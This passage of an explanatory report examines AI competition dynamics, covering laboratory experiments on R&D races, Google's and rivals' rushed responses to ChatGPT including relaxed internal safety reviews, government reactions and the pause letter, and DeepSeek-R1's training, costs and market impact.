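Even when people invest most in a level race, rivalry may not be the reason. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. Players invested most when they were close, but this could largely be explained by assuming that people usually choose the better option and sometimes make mistakes, without any concern about the rival. In most versions of the race, one player eventually took a lasting lead.

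*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) tested the step-by-step model with 86 people in Zurich. A leader received 200 points per round and a laggard nothing. Level players received 100 points each in one version (D = 0.5) and nothing in the other (D = 1). On their turn, players could buy up to an 80% chance of moving ahead, at a steeply rising price, and laggards got 30 percentage points of that chance free. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round in some sessions and an 80% chance in others.

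| | Change in investment when level players earn nothing instead of 100 |
|---|---|
| Level players, long games | up about 10 percentage points (35%) |
| Level players, short games | up about 6 points (28%) |
| Laggards, long games | down about 6 points (20%) |
| Laggards, short games | down about 11 points (42%) |

Both effects therefore went in the predicted direction. Laggards were less discouraged in long games, presumably because they could hope to catch up and then take the lead. These percentages imply that in long games with full competition, level players invested enough for about a 38% chance of success, and laggards enough for about 24%. When level players could split the profit, they invested almost the same amount as laggards, so being level increased investment only when it was unprofitable to be level.

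However, the experiment behind the fivefold jump could not show whether leaders would relax if they were free to invest, because they had no turn to invest until the laggard caught up. In a second experiment, with 118 people and 50 rounds, players could get more than one step ahead. The best technology a pair reached rose from an average of 11.7 steps with no competition to 13.5 with full competition. Innovation kept rising with competition, so there was no inverted U.

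Silipo (2005), as summarised by Kassab and Xie, let players choose between competing and cooperating on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the end of the race.

### Predictions for AI

News that a rival has drawn level should make both companies work harder, because the former leader wants its advantage back and the former follower is now one step away from leading. The effect should be strongest where customers can easily switch between similar products, because being level is least profitable there. News that a follower has narrowed the gap without closing it should have a similar but weaker effect. If the experiments are a guide, the increase will be noticeable but far less than fivefold.

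News that a rival has moved far ahead could have the opposite effect and lead the follower to give up and save its money. In the 1983 model, this lets the leader slow down too, so the race slows without any agreement.

How much a large gap discourages followers depends on what comes after the current contest. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared repeated small prizes with one large prize that also counted past performance. With repeated prizes, people who had fallen behind tried harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, but with a single prize, falling behind intimidated them. Competition over chatbots looks more like the contest with repeated prizes, since each new model gives followers another chance. If companies came to believe that a lead in self-improving AI would be permanent, the race would be closer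 to one for a single prize. A follower might then hurry while the gap was small or give up once it was large.

Andrews' *Two Ways to the Top* models firms that can choose between ordinary research and a radical approach. When the radical approach becomes cheaper, a follower that is far behind puts in more effort, but one that is close behind puts in less, because falling behind now does it less harm. A laboratory with a promising alternative method might therefore carry on after news that would otherwise have discouraged it.

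### Where AI differs from the models

Leading AI companies keep doing research, as Anthropic's recent acceleration shows. In the step-by-step model, the leader does no research because the gap is limited to one step, which makes the equations solvable. An AI company can get further ahead than that, and customers may pay more for the larger lead. A leader already working near its limit can add less effort when a rival catches up, so the model probably overstates the increase in effort.

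Profits differ too. Companies such as OpenAI have spent more than they earned for years, and investors have covered the difference. In the model, effort depends on the difference in profit between one position and the next, so subtracting the same loss from all three positions leaves every firm's effort unchanged, as long as it can stay in business. But a rival's success may frighten the investors of a company that loses money, forcing it to cut back even if it would rather keep competing.

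Ideas also spread quickly between AI laboratories. Researchers change employers and publish papers, developers release open-weight models, and a competitor can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the step-by-step model, faster copying makes a lead less valuable because the lead ends sooner. When competition is fierce, raising the copying rate, h, from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the effort of a firm level with its rival from 1.32 to 1.00. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Kassab and Xie found the reverse in their experiment, where players invested more after a round in which both had gained a free point. But in their game only players who did research could learn from a rival, which gave them a reason to keep investing. Which effect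 is larger in AI probably depends on how much expertise a company needs to copy a rival.

The firms in the step-by-step model also know exactly how far apart they are, so the model rules out surprises and false alarms. Applying it to AI therefore means assuming that each company acts on what it believes the gap to be.

None of these models includes safety. Effort costs money and makes innovations arrive sooner, but a firm that hurries puts nobody else at risk. Hiring more researchers and shortening testing are therefore equivalent in these models. More recent models, including Gan's, add a risk of disaster that all competitors share.

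## ChatGPT and the reaction at Google and elsewhere, 2022 to 2023

### What Google had in November 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could rival it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design these models use, in 2017. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and another, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in 2021. From August 2022 consumers could try a limited version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports a claim by Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, that the company had meant to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. If he was right, Google would have launched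 a public chatbot at some point even without ChatGPT.

Google's executives said they were holding back because the technology was unreliable. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, said in an interview that it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce text without any controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). After ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told employees that wrong answers carried far more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. There was also a legal worry, because a search engine that gives one answer in its own words may be liable if the answer does harm, which is less likely if it only lists links.

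Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported in December 2022 that advertising had brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue the year before. People who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. This is Arrow's replacement effect, and it makes Google's stated caution hard to judge, because the company would have had reason to hold LaMDA back whether it was protecting its search business or worried about misinformation. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI team, thought that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might have supplied one by threatening its core business.

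Chatbots had not become more truthful between November and December, so Google's change of course supports Gebru's reading. But ChatGPT had also shown Google's managers what the public would tolerate. In November Meta, the owner of Facebook, had withdrawn Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, after three days of criticism for inaccuracy and bias. Its chatbot Blenderbot, released that August, had attracted little interest, which Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed on its having been "made safe". ChatGPT routinely made factual errors and still gained more than a million users in five days. The surprise was mostly its adoption, since its underlying technology, according to Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

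### From the "code red" to Gemini

According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took nine days to change the company's whole agenda and order a set of AI products. Later in December, Grant and Metz reported that management had declared a "code red". Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with harmful content) and other groups to work on new AI products until its developer conference in May. In The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, Pichai later insisted that someone else had declared the code red. According to Search Engine Journal, he did not dispute having urged his teams to move quickly.

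Google was still somewhat cautious at first. One idea was to limit prototypes to 500,000 users, according to Li in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*.

Pichai also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019. A New York Times report of January 2023, reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes several meetings in December at which they reviewed the company's AI strategy and approved plans to add chatbot features to search. Google now intended to unveil more than 20 products during 2023. It probably didn't start all of them because of ChatGPT, since less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release executives were already reviewing an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen that they expected to show in May. Other projects, such as a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and an application for viewing shoes in 3D,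 would have done little to help Google compete with OpenAI. Also in January, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts, which it blamed on earlier over-hiring and a slowing economy.

The work on LaMDA was a more direct response. In a memo that CNBC obtained, managers told the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects and advised some employees to skip unrelated meetings. By late January employees were testing "Apprentice Bard", a LaMDA chatbot that had replaced Meena inside the company. They also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the children's fathers come in. LaMDA correctly answered that there were now seven people in the room, while ChatGPT answered five. But one employee noted with amazement that ChatGPT's answers to a coding interview would have earned it a job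 as a level 3 engineer. A few selected examples can't show which system was better, but they fit Riedl's view that Google was not far behind technically.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, according to Fortune's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023), and Microsoft presented its own chatbot the next day. In Google's launch material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A quick search would have shown that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took that picture in 2004 (Fortune, 2023). Alphabet's shares fell 9%, a loss of about $100 billion in a day, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Dean had warned of this kind of damage, although some investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's announcement.

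On 21 March Google opened Bard to some users, and Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). The first version used a small, efficient form of LaMDA. According to The Decoder, Pichai said Google chose it because the company wanted to proceed carefully and learn what people would ask, and he compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. Small models are also cheaper to run. Google had therefore brought its launch forward without offering its best model.

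In April 2023 Google merged its two AI research labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. They had existed side by side for almost a decade, as Bouchard recounts, and DeepMind had been very independent since Google bought it in 2014. A merger can stop two teams from competing for the same researchers and chips. Google had reasons to merge them before ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that the new competition made it urgent.

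Google released Gemini, the merged laboratory's first major model, on 6 December 2023, according to *Top Google executive* (Capelouto, 2023). Google took 111 days after ChatGPT's release to open a chatbot built on technology it already had, and just over a year to release a new model meant to match OpenAI's best. Development of Bard sped up in the meantime. The Information reported that the Bard team had grown to several hundred people, that features which might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week, and that legal reviews could be finished in a day.

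Google kept competing after it fell behind, and it eventually closed the gap. In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own "code red" over Google's progress (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, Google was reporting 900 million regular users of its chatbot, by then also called Gemini, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

### What happened to Google's safety reviews

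Internal slides, recordings and employee interviews that journalists obtained in early 2023 indicate that Google relaxed some of its safety checks when it released Bard early.

The slides described in the Khaleej Times reprint set out a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Google pressed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects sooner, looked for ways to let development teams review their own work, and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. For the chatbot version of search, Google prioritised accuracy, safety and keeping out misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false material but not to prevent it entirely. Google's analysis had found that its tools for recognising hateful, sexual or violent content performed worse than OpenAI reported for its own.

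Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, also put pressure on the executives who reviewed new technology. He told them at a meeting that AI was the company's priority and that they should fast-track it, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times investigation. Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. The account comes from a recording in which Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff.

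Gennai had meanwhile told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products in several categories before release. According to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she suggested that the score for "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias, might not have to reach 99%, and that 80 or 85% could be enough for a launch. One employee who tried Bard before its launch found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February another posted an internal message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

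In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release in a risk evaluation. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the evaluation. She also said reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had decided to go ahead.

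The two sides disagree about whether Gennai weakened the description of the risks, but her own explanation confirms that the reviewers had no say in whether to launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also expected the public to forgive mistakes in anything called an experiment. So the experiment label made the launch easier to defend inside and outside the company.

Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. It said it had released Bard as a limited experiment, with continued training, guardrails and disclaimers, because of the internal debates. Some employees agreed that the checks were sufficient and thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

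Google's products still had to score 100% on child safety, and Gennai's team still had to review research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics, identity and children. Google also kept its review processes for research papers and for its cloud business. Two employees said most other ethics reviews were voluntary, but nothing suggests they had been compulsory before ChatGPT. Discontent among Google's ethics researchers also predated the code red. Many traced it to the departures of Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute over research on the risks of large language models.

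Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, and the Times spoke to 15 people at Google and Microsoft. Some had left in protest, and people who are satisfied with a safety process rarely contact reporters. But the documents and Gennai's replies support the main claims. The Green Lane, Gennai's advice on fairness scores and Walker's instruction all date from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the people involved explicitly linked them to the need to move faster. These three actions are better evidence of racing than the long list of products.

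### Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Anthropic

Microsoft had started earlier, investing $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. The version of Bing that Microsoft presented on 7 February 2023, which added OpenAI's technology to the search engine, was therefore already planned, though ChatGPT's popularity made it more urgent. After the surprise of ChatGPT, the speed of Microsoft's launch also caught Google off guard, Mollman (2023) reported.

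Microsoft's breakup of a large technology ethics team, one of its most criticised decisions, also began before ChatGPT's release, in October 2022. The company laid off the remaining members in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. An email from that month shows the pressure after ChatGPT more clearly. In it, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks, though Google's later recovery is evidence against this.

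At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster. In China, the established search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and lost $3 billion in market value, according to Fortune. Like Google, Baidu had hurried to show investors a response to ChatGPT and disappointed them.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it generally did not publish capabilities research and was careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. It said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic announced Claude to the general public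 on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT.

This is a rare case of a laboratory choosing not to cause a surprise. If Anthropic had released Claude in mid-2022, it might have set off the same scramble several months sooner, though as a little-known company it might have attracted far less attention. The explanation comes from Anthropic itself, and other considerations, such as the cost of serving millions of users, may have played a part. Even by Anthropic's account, its restraint depended on what rivals did. Once they had released comparable systems, withholding Claude would do little to slow the field and would leave the company without customers.

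### How governments responded

While companies hurried to release products, most governments that reacted to ChatGPT looked for ways to control it. In early April 2023, President Joe Biden said companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. When asked whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be. Governments took several measures between the end of March and December 2023.

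| Date | Measure | Preparation before ChatGPT | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority blocks ChatGPT | None specific to chatbots; the authority applied existing privacy law | OpenAI made changes and restored the service after about four weeks |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven American companies make safety commitments to the White House | None | The companies promised testing before release, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise |
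| 15 August 2023 | China's interim rules on generative AI take effect | Rules on AI-generated media, issued days before ChatGPT's release | Providers of many public services had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI | Non-binding principles published in October 2022 | Developers of the largest models had to report training plans and safety test results |
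| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | None | 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration with no binding limits |
| 8 December 2023 | European Union negotiators agree on the AI Act | A draft law proposed in April 2021 | The final law included duties for makers of general-purpose models |

China's rules had the most immediate effect on releases. The first draft, published in April 2023, would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was truthful. The final version required them only to take effective steps to make the data more truthful, and it exempted systems that companies developed but did not offer to the public in China. Chinese companies could therefore keep training while they waited for permission to launch. Baidu showed Ernie Bot to the press and to invited users in March, but opened it to the general public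 only at the end of August, after obtaining approval. The government was mainly concerned with what chatbots might tell Chinese users, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it wanted its companies to develop AI more slowly.

The American order required reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. It did not limit how large or capable a model could be. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

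At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain set up an institute to test such models. Several leading companies agreed to let governments examine new systems before release, but China did not join that agreement.

One reason for this caution may be that ChatGPT did not look like a victory for a foreign power, at least in Washington. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are all American, so the United States gained whichever of them won. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said in January 2023 that people had expected China to put pressure on American companies, but start-ups were doing it instead. This can't be the whole explanation, because Britain, Italy and China were all reacting to a foreign product. Governments also had less to lose in the short run than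 a search company. Those that did see a rival abroad were already competing with it. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and tightened the rules a year later, two weeks before the summit.

### The request for a six-month pause

The best-known call for restraint came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In late March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. They did not ask anyone to withdraw an existing product or to stop research in general.

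The letter called for a public, verifiable pause covering all the important developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers could not arrange it quickly. But it offered no way to check whether a company was secretly training a larger model, and no government had the means to do so. A laboratory that stopped would have had to trust the others to stop too, four months into a race in which executives thought every week mattered.

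No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. So for a while the leading company may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, but on its own schedule and without promising to continue. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so that model was not a product of the rush.

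Google used the same six months to catch up. In May Pichai announced that Gemini was in training, and when Google released it in December, it claimed the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk, too, was raising money for an AI company of his own by mid-April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023). That company, xAI, introduced its first chatbot in November. No government ordered a moratorium, and the six months the signatories had asked for ended in September.

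## DeepSeek-R1: what was new, and how markets and companies reacted

The companies that alarmed one another after ChatGPT were mostly American. The company that caused alarm in January 2025 was DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, that had grown out of a hedge fund. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two models share a design, and most of the cost of R1 was the cost of training V3.

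### How V3 and R1 work

V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of small sub-networks, the "experts", and a component called a router selects which of them to use for each token. V3's router selects 8 out of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), and every token also passes through shared experts. Because the amount of calculation depends mostly on the parameters in use, V3 can store as much as a very large model but costs far less to train and run.

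The idea was not new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, notes that Google had used it for translation in 2020 and that many papers about it had appeared during 2024. DeepSeek's own contribution was mostly careful engineering, which it described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It did many of the calculations with less precise numbers, which take less time and memory. It had chips exchange data while they calculated, so they seldom had to wait. It also found a better way to keep all the experts busy, by slightly lowering the router's score for any expert that was getting too many tokens.

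To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that rewards a model for good answers. It chose problems whose answers a simple program can check, such as mathematics questions with one correct number or programming tasks with a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned almost entirely this way. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and received a reward for each correct one, plus a reward for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm then made the better answers more likely.

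The size of each adjustment depended on the answer's "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are correct, each correct answer's advantage falls to about 0.6. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard problems, and it learns nothing when all 16 answers are right or all are wrong.

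During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and it increasingly checked and revised its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to do so at this stage. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It later added about 800,000 selected examples and another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

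DeepSeek compared the results with those of o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had first released as a preview in September 2024.

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
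| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 improved most on mathematics and programming contests, where answers are quick to check. It improved less at repairing software, because the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, since o1 was difficult to use from mainland China, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little. R1 also did well outside DeepSeek's own tests. On 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

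R1's capability was surprising because it came from DeepSeek. OpenAI had already reached the same level, but it had kept its method secret, while DeepSeek published its own and let anyone download the model.

### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million. It first gave a separate figure for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

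| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The V3 figure is roughly what someone would pay to rent the chips and repeat the final training run once. It leaves out salaries and all the earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek said in the same paragraph as the total that it excluded research, but Bank of America still called the claim "misleading" because of this omission, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Other people's comparisons were more misleading than the figure, because they often compared the cost of one training run with an American company's total spending.

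Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, makes a fairer comparison. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", and that it was still better than V3 at some important tasks. DeepSeek had therefore spent perhaps a fifth as much, not a hundredth or a thousandth. Amodei also cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If those reports were right, its total spending was not vastly different from an American laboratory's.

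Amodei argued that even the real saving was only normal progress. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be behind the American models by a factor of two, so he would have expected it to cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. By this calculation, $5.6 million is on trend if the American model cost about $45 million, which is consistent with what he wrote about Claude. The fourfold and twofold figures are rough guesses, and Amodei leads a competitor of DeepSeek, but the calculation does make it doubtful that V3 departed from the trend.

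The R1 figure needs even more care because it excludes the cost of V3, without which R1 would not exist. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million for the final training runs. That total still excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used other chips. Outside estimates of V3's full development cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

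DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' spending. At the end of January, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. Nobody outside the company can tell how much these answers helped. In the step-by-step model, training on them would count as free copying.

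### Why the market fell in January and not in December

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January and charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, against OpenAI's $60 for o1. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, saw its shares rise that week. Over the weekend DeepSeek's phone app became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in one day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Shares in Broadcom, which also designs chips, and in the manufacturers TSMC and ASML also fell, according to Fortune (2025).

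Investors feared that if good AI needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He argued that when a discovery makes training twice as efficient, companies spend the same money on a better model rather than halve their budgets. Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "test time scaling", letting a model calculate for longer when it answers, which also requires chips. Anthropic and Nvidia both had an interest in saying that demand for chips would last, but Nvidia's largest customers did not cut their spending plans, and its shares reached a new record in June.

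The cost figure that frightened investors came from December, when DeepSeek published it with V3. The R1 paper of January contained no cost for R1, although BGR, a technology news site, reported that it did. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the market's fall to the December figure together with R1's low price. Amodei considered V3 "the real innovation" and wrote that Anthropic had noticed it at the time. In the V3 report, DeepSeek also explained that it had used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning, so an attentive reader could have learned in December that R1 was coming.

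V3 was easier to ignore than R1. It came out during the holidays and matched American models that were already more than six months old, whereas R1 matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling. Hardly anyone outside the field had tried V3, because DeepSeek's phone app did not appear until January. The app's success probably best explains why the market fell when it did, since R1's scores and price had already been public for a week. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* also linked the fall to the chatbot's popularity. Investors apparently noticed DeepSeek's surprisingly low costs only after the app's unexpected popularity drew their attention.

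Amodei suspected that people liked R1 partly because they could watch it reason, while o1 showed only its final answer. He thought R1 was the first model to show its reasoning. DeepSeek had already offered a preview with visible reasoning in November, but few people had used it.

### What competitors changed

On the evening of 27 January Sam Altman called R1 "impressive", wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", and promised, "we will pull up some releases." Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, roughly on its existing schedule. The company had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had said it was about two weeks away. The full o3 model, which OpenAI had planned to release shortly after o3-mini, did not arrive until April. OpenAI may have brought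 forward other releases, but neither of these models is evidence that it did.

R1 seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI gave its users. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, although OpenAI had until then offered its reasoning models only to paying customers. On the day o3-mini launched, he said OpenAI would soon show more of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI made the change on 6 February.

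Managers at Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek, according to a report by The Information recounted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*. Two teams were to find out how DeepSeek had cut its costs, a third was to investigate its training data, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Llama, Meta's family of models (Neowin, *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*). Meta replied that it regularly evaluated all competing models. That is probably true, but executives were worried that the next Llama would not match DeepSeek's models, according to reporting relayed by The Decoder.

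Meta had more reason to worry than OpenAI. Llama had been the best-known family of open-weight models, and DeepSeek now claimed to have a stronger one. DeepSeek had also used R1's answers to train two Llama models to reason better, and had released the resulting models. Llama 4, launched on 5 April, was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts. Meta had probably chosen that design before it set up the war rooms, since ten weeks is a short time to redesign and train a large model, but the war rooms may have influenced some details.

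Chinese competitors reacted too. On 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba released a model that it said outperformed V3. In February Baidu announced that it would make Ernie Bot free and publish the weights of its next models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better, so the decision to publish weights was one of the clearest reversals that followed R1.

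Amodei responded by arguing for stricter export controls on AI chips, as he had a few weeks before R1. He expected every laboratory to adopt DeepSeek's efficiencies and then spend just as much on stronger models, which would leave the number of chips as the main difference between countries. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China might smuggle tens of thousands of chips but could hardly smuggle millions.

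Amodei answered the objection that DeepSeek had succeeded despite export controls by saying that many of its chips had probably been legal when they were shipped, and that it had not been much shorter of chips than American companies. He also thought that whoever led might use AI to build better AI and so make a temporary lead permanent, which is why he saw a rival's progress as a reason to widen the gap.

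OpenAI's most visible change, the release of open-weight models, took longer. On 31 January, when users asked about publishing model weights, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" but that a new approach was not its highest priority. Two months later he announced an open-weight model, saying that the company had considered one for a long time but had put other work first. OpenAI therefore probably had the idea before R1, but R1 plausibly made it a higher priority. OpenAI planned to release the model in early summer and postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

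## How the United States government responded to DeepSeek-R1, and the comparison with Sputnik

Donald Trump had been president for one week when Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025. He had already made several decisions on AI that were not reactions to DeepSeek, though they are easily mistaken for them. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, he revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and ordered a review of export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and other sensitive goods abroad. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies to spend $500 billion of private money on data centres. On 23 January he signed an order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

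Over the rest of the year the government acted against DeepSeek several times, but it also relaxed some of its controls on chips.

| Date | Measure | Connection with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
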